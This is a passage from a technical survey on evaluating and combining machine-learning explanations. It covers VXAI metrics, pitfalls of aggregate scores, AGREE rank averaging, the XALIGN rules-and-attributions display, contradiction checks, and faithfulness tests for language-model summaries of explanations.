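Dembinsky and colleagues reduce the list to qualities that a computer can measure. They merge correctness and completeness into fidelity, compactness and covariate complexity into parsimony, and coherence and contrastivity into plausibility. They keep continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations) and consistency (repeated runs give the same explanation), and add coverage and efficiency. They drop composition, confidence, context and controllability, mainly because these depend on the display or the user, or describe extra information. A record limited to the resulting seven qualities would therefore omit some differences that affected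 the experiments with human readers, such as awkward wording.

The VXAI framework sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. It classifies each group by the quality it measures, the types of explanation it suits, and how far the test has to intervene. Some tests need only the explanation, while others involve changing the input, retraining the model or using data with a known answer.

Of the 41 groups, 15 apply to every type of explanation or could be adapted to do so. These include explanation length, running time, and stability across repeated runs and similar inputs. Another 19, including validity, belong to a single type.

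Dembinsky and colleagues found no published examples of many possible uses of these metrics. For explanations in ordinary language, they found published uses of only two groups of metrics, but think that 17 could apply. For concept-based explanations, they found uses of six groups and think that 22 could apply. For attributions, they found uses of 25 groups.

Adapting a metric can also change what it measures. An entry in the online VXAI catalogue from DFKI, Dembinsky and colleagues' research center in Germany, covers tests that compare explanations across several models trained on the same data. For attributions, researchers measure how similar the scores from two models are. For counterfactuals, they check whether a change that flips the first model's output also flips the second's. A correlation of 0.8 and a success rate of 80% would both go in the same field, but they wouldn't show that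 the two methods had done equally well. According to the entry, high agreement across models also isn't always a good sign, because different models may produce the same output for different valid reasons.

In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a narrower record, a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the five choices behind an attribution and the evidence for the result. The survey treats counterfactuals as answers to a different question and leaves them out. The table shows how one could adapt the checklist to counterfactuals.

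| Item for an attribution | Equivalent for a counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Model and the output to explain | the same, plus the desired output |
| Definition of a feature, and how the display treats scores | definition of a feature, and which features may change |
| Reference | none, because the comparison is with the original input |
| Meaning of an absent feature, or choice of altered inputs | measure of distance, and limits on realistic changes |
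| Path or sampling method | search method |
| Axioms that the method satisfies | a different set of axioms, such as Amgoud and Cooper's |
| Approximation error and random seeds | the same |
| Check that the explanation changes when the model does | the same |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | validity, and how much the proposed change varies for similar inputs |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | the same heading, but different weaknesses |

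Most headings carry over, but half of the entries need different content, so a shared record works best with a common first part and a separate second part for each query class.

The survey fills in its checklist for TreeSHAP on a credit model with 14 features. It lists 1,000 training samples as the reference and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which can distort the attribution each receives. It also reports a faithfulness score of 0.012 but no measure of stability, although a completed checklist should include at least one of each. Readers can spot this gap quickly because the format is fixed.

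### Why one total score misleads

Evaluators may want to combine the numbers in the records into one score. Suppose method A scores 0.90 on fidelity and 0.50 on sparsity, while method B scores 0.80 and 0.70, and higher is better on both metrics. An evaluator rescales each metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the two rescaled scores. A gets 1 for fidelity and 0 for sparsity, B gets the reverse, and they tie at 0.5.

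The evaluator then adds either method C, which scores 0.40 on fidelity and 0.60 on sparsity, or method D, which scores 0.85 on fidelity and 0.10 on sparsity.

| Methods in the comparison | Total for A | Total for B | Total for the added method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | tie |
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | B |
| A, B and D | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.25 | A |

B beats C on both metrics, and A beats D on both, so nobody should choose C or D. Yet adding one of them decides whether A or B wins, even though nothing about A or B has changed. Adding C extends the range of fidelity scores from 0.10 to 0.50, so A's lead of 0.10 covers only a fifth of the scale. Adding D extends the range of sparsity scores from 0.20 to 0.60, so B's lead of 0.20 covers only a third.

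An average can also hide a fatal fault. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a method that names the same concept for every input, so its explanations are short and perfectly stable but worthless. The method would also be fast and cover every case. If it scored 1 on five qualities and 0 on fidelity and plausibility, its average would be 5/7, or 0.71.

Some researchers use a harmonic mean, which falls to 0 when any score is 0, so the worthless method would score 0. The ranking of A and B would still reverse, because with rescaled scores B wins when C is included and A wins when D is. Fixing the ends of the scale prevents this reversal, for example with 0 for a random explanation and 1 for a perfect one. Dembinsky and colleagues mention both approaches but find no consensus on how to combine metrics.

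Totals across query classes are also a problem because some scores don't exist. An attribution, for example, has no proximity score, while a counterfactual does. Entering 0 penalises the attribution on a metric that doesn't apply to it. Leaving proximity out means the attribution's total covers fewer metrics than the counterfactual's, so the two totals don't measure the same thing.

The safest alternative is to report the scores separately. Readers can then discard any method that another one *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In the example, this removes C and D but leaves A and B. Dominance needs no weights, but it often leaves several methods to choose from, especially with many metrics.

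The choice between A and B depends on how much fidelity matters relative to sparsity. On the original scores, A leads by 0.10 on fidelity and B leads by 0.20 on sparsity, so A is better only if fidelity gets more than two thirds of the total weight. An auditor might weight fidelity that heavily, but a designer of letters to loan applicants might not. If they fix the weights before seeing the results and use the original scores, adding C or D can't change the order of A and B.

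Dembinsky and colleagues suggest a rough order of priority: fidelity, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, and finally coverage and efficiency. They stress that priorities depend on the use. Applied strictly, the order would favor a method that led on fidelity by 0.001, no matter how badly it did on everything else. It is more practical to set a minimum for fidelity, discard the methods that fall short, and compare the rest on what the reader needs.

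### Averaging attributions

Explanations of one output are easiest to combine when they are of the same type. Attributions all give one number per feature, so software can convert each method's scores to ranks and average the ranks. Using ranks avoids mixing the different scales of LIME and SHAP, and averaging means practitioners don't have to pick a favorite method when explanations conflict.

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, give more weight to methods that agree with the others:

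1. Rank the features separately for each method.
2. Measure how well each pair of methods agrees.
3. Average each method's agreement with the others to get its confidence weight.
4. Average the ranks using these weights.

Agreement between explanations can be measured by the overlap between their top features or by a new measure called case alignment. To compare LIME and SHAP, case alignment finds the cases whose LIME explanations are most similar to the current case's LIME explanation, then checks whether their SHAP explanations are also similar to its SHAP explanation. On film reviews with 500 features, overlap often fell almost to zero, while case alignment stayed fairly stable.

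The researchers tested the combined ranks on eight data sets by using them as feature weights in a simple predictor that looks up the five most similar cases, and measuring its performance. For explanations of single outputs, AGREE matched or beat a plain average of the ranks on seven of the eight data sets. For explanations of a whole model, it brought no significant improvement. Case alignment also did no better than simple overlap as a source of weights.

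This test shows whether the weights help predict outcomes in the data. It gives only indirect evidence about the neural network, which may rely on other features. Counting ties as successes may also overstate AGREE's advantage over the plain average.

Weighting methods by agreement has a more basic problem, because most of them can miss the same feature. For the earlier two-pixel model, four methods gave (0, 1), and only the plain gradient, which gave (−1, 1), showed that the first pixel matters. If we rank the pixels by their absolute scores and split ties evenly, the first pixel has an average rank of 1.9 out of 2. AGREE would move it even closer to last place by giving the gradient less weight.

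Averaging explanations makes sense when they differ only because of errors in estimating the same quantity. For example, ten runs of KernelSHAP with different random samples all estimate the same Shapley values, so their average is usually more accurate than a single run. Removal and Shapley values, however, measure different quantities. For the three-feature classifier, removal gives (1, 0, 0) and the Shapley values are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Both are correct, but their average, about (0.83, 0.08, 0.08), measures neither the effect of removing each feature nor the feature's fair share of the output.

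Counterfactuals are hard to average even with each other. The classifier has two minimal counterfactuals, "set a to 0" and "set b and c to 0". They have no change in common, and combining them flips the output but makes more changes than necessary. The midpoint between the two resulting inputs has every feature at 1/2, which isn't a possible input. Pirie and colleagues leave counterfactuals to future work.

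Combining explanations of different types is harder still, because there is no natural average of a score such as "a scores 2/3" and a counterfactual such as "set b and c to 0". Converting the counterfactual into scores first would lose the information that b and c are changed together.

### Rules and attributions side by side

The alternative is to display the explanations together without merging them. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) does this for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The software divides each feature's values into ranges and draws a grid. Each cell's color shows the average attribution for cases in one range, and a square inside the cell shows how many of the forest's rules for the chosen class use that range. Separate grids show TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. The software doesn't measure agreement, so users judge it by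 eye.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tried the display on the German Credit dataset, with a forest of 200 trees that classified 75.67% of 300 test applicants correctly. The rules and all three attribution methods linked savings below 100 marks to bad credit. For other installment plans, the three attribution methods agreed with each other, but the rules pointed in the opposite direction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues call this a contradiction and advise caution about the feature.

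When a rule count and an attribution disagree, they may not really contradict each other. A rule count is the number of paths through the trees that use a certain value, while an attribution reflects how far the value moves the prediction. Suppose 100 applicants in one tree share a value. Nine paths lead one applicant each to "bad credit", and a single path leads the other 91 to "good credit". Counting rules links the value to "bad credit" by nine to one, even though the tree labels 91% of these applicants good. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues make a similar point about their second data set, on ice in clouds, where the minimum height of an event appeared in many rules for all three classes but had little effect on the attributions.

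Differences between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are more suspicious, because both estimate Shapley values. On several features of German Credit, TreeSHAP showed a clear effect while KernelSHAP stayed close to zero. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest that this is due to differences in how the methods work, including KernelSHAP's use of sampling. Method records would provide the settings needed to run the four-step check described earlier, which can separate a difference in settings from sampling error.

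Three experts then tried the software on the cloud data. All agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction and that the display would help them avoid trusting the model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, who had little background in explanation methods, had more trouble than the others connecting the rules with the attributions. The study shows only that the display appeals to experts, because it had three participants, no comparison tool and no test of whether participants could predict the model's outputs.

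### Separating contradictions from different answers

Readers who see explanations side by side still have to work out which conflicts are real. A summary can help more if every statement is paired with a query and checked against the model. The table does this for the three-feature classifier at a = b = c = 1, and includes an incorrect rule of the kind a faulty tool might produce.

| Statement | Query | Check | Result |
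|---|---|---|---|
| Removal gives b a score of 0 | Does the output drop when b alone goes to 0? | run a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | output 1, so true |
| The Shapley value of b is 1/6 | What is b's average credit relative to all zeros? | run all eight inputs | true |
| Setting b and c to 0 flips the output | Which changes flip the output? | run a = 1, b = c = 0 | output 0, so true |
| a = b = 1 is enough for output 1 | Which values guarantee the output? | run a = b = 1 with c = 0 and with c = 1 | output 1 both times, so true |
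| a = 1 is enough for output 1 | Which values guarantee the output? | run a = 1, b = c = 0 | output 0, so false |

The removal score, the Shapley value and the counterfactual are all correct answers to different questions, even though they seem to disagree about b. The incorrect rule does contradict the counterfactual, because it implies that the output is 1 whenever a is 1, and the counterfactual is an input with a = 1 and output 0.

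Software could detect this kind of contradiction without knowing the whole model. If a rule is supposed to guarantee an output, any valid counterfactual has to change at least one feature in the rule, or the rule is false. For rules that hold only with high probability, such as Anchor's, one counterexample isn't enough to refute them, so the software has to estimate how often the rule fails.

A similar check works for removal. If a feature's score is 0, setting that feature alone to its reference value can't flip the output, so a counterfactual that makes only this change contradicts the score. Software that applied the same check to Shapley values would report false contradictions, because a Shapley value of 0 doesn't always mean that the feature has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 at both the input (1, 1) and the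 reference (0, 0). Each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are 0. Yet setting either feature to 0 changes the output to 1.

With the false rule removed, a summary of the classifier's output could read:

> The model's output is 1. Setting a to 0 would change it, and so would setting both b and c to 0, but setting only b or only c to 0 would not. The output stays at 1 as long as a and at least one of b and c are 1. With an all-zero input as the baseline, Shapley values attribute 2/3 of the output to a and 1/6 each to b and c.

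Each sentence makes clear which question it answers. The summary leaves out the removal scores because they follow from the second sentence. It could also leave out the Shapley values if the reader only wants to know what would change the output.

A shorter summary, "the output depended mainly on a", could mislead a reader. Someone who took it to mean that the output always equals a would be wrong about only one of the eight possible inputs, a = 1, b = c = 0, which the second counterfactual describes. A summary of a model with thousands of features can't include everything, so the writer has to decide which questions the reader will ask. A refused applicant may need only the changes that would lead to approval, while an auditor may also need the conditions under which the model would refuse any applicant.

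### Summaries written by language models

A language model could turn a collection of explanations into a paragraph like the one above. The experts who tried XALIGN suggested adding a plain-language summary, but Kathirgamanathan and colleagues leave this to future work and report no results on it. The conversational system in *TalkToModel* chooses a kind of explanation to suit each question, so it doesn't have to merge several. Participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* felt that written explanations helped them, but that isn't evidence that the texts were faithful.

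Existing metrics offer limited help. The two groups of VXAI metrics with published uses on ordinary language measure whether similar inputs get similar texts and whether a text matches a reference answer. For text generated from fixed templates, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend evaluating the underlying explanation directly, which works because a template only puts an existing result into words. But a language model can also leave out a condition or add a connection, so its summary could be false even when the attribution and counterfactual it summarises are correct.

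A test of faithfulness would therefore have to compare the text with both the explanations and the lending model. Suppose an attribution wrongly ranks age above income, and the language model repeats the mistake. The error then comes from the attribution, which the text reports accurately. If the attribution correctly ranks income first and the text puts age first, the language model introduced the error. An evaluator who checks only the text against the lending model would find an error in both cases but wouldn't know which part of the system to fix.

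An evaluator can run such a test by splitting the summary into separate claims, identifying the query behind each one, and tracing each claim to an explanation. The evaluator can then run the lending model on inputs that would show whether the claim is true. A claim like "raising income by $5,000 would lead to approval" can be checked with one run, but "income mattered" is too vague to check. The evaluator also needs to look for omissions, because a summary can be true in every sentence and still leave out the only change an applicant could realistically make.

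Language models also pick up assumptions in training about what matters in a loan decision. To check whether a summary depends on the explanations, an evaluator could swap the scores for income and age before passing them to the language model. If the summary still puts income first, it reflects those assumptions rather than the scores. This matters most when the lending model relies on an unexpected feature, because the summary may then describe the features people expected instead.

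Finally, a faithful summary still has to help its readers. An experiment could compare the uplift from the merged text with the uplift from the separate explanations and from the best of them alone. The last comparison matters because more material doesn't always help, as Hase and Bansal found with their Composite display.
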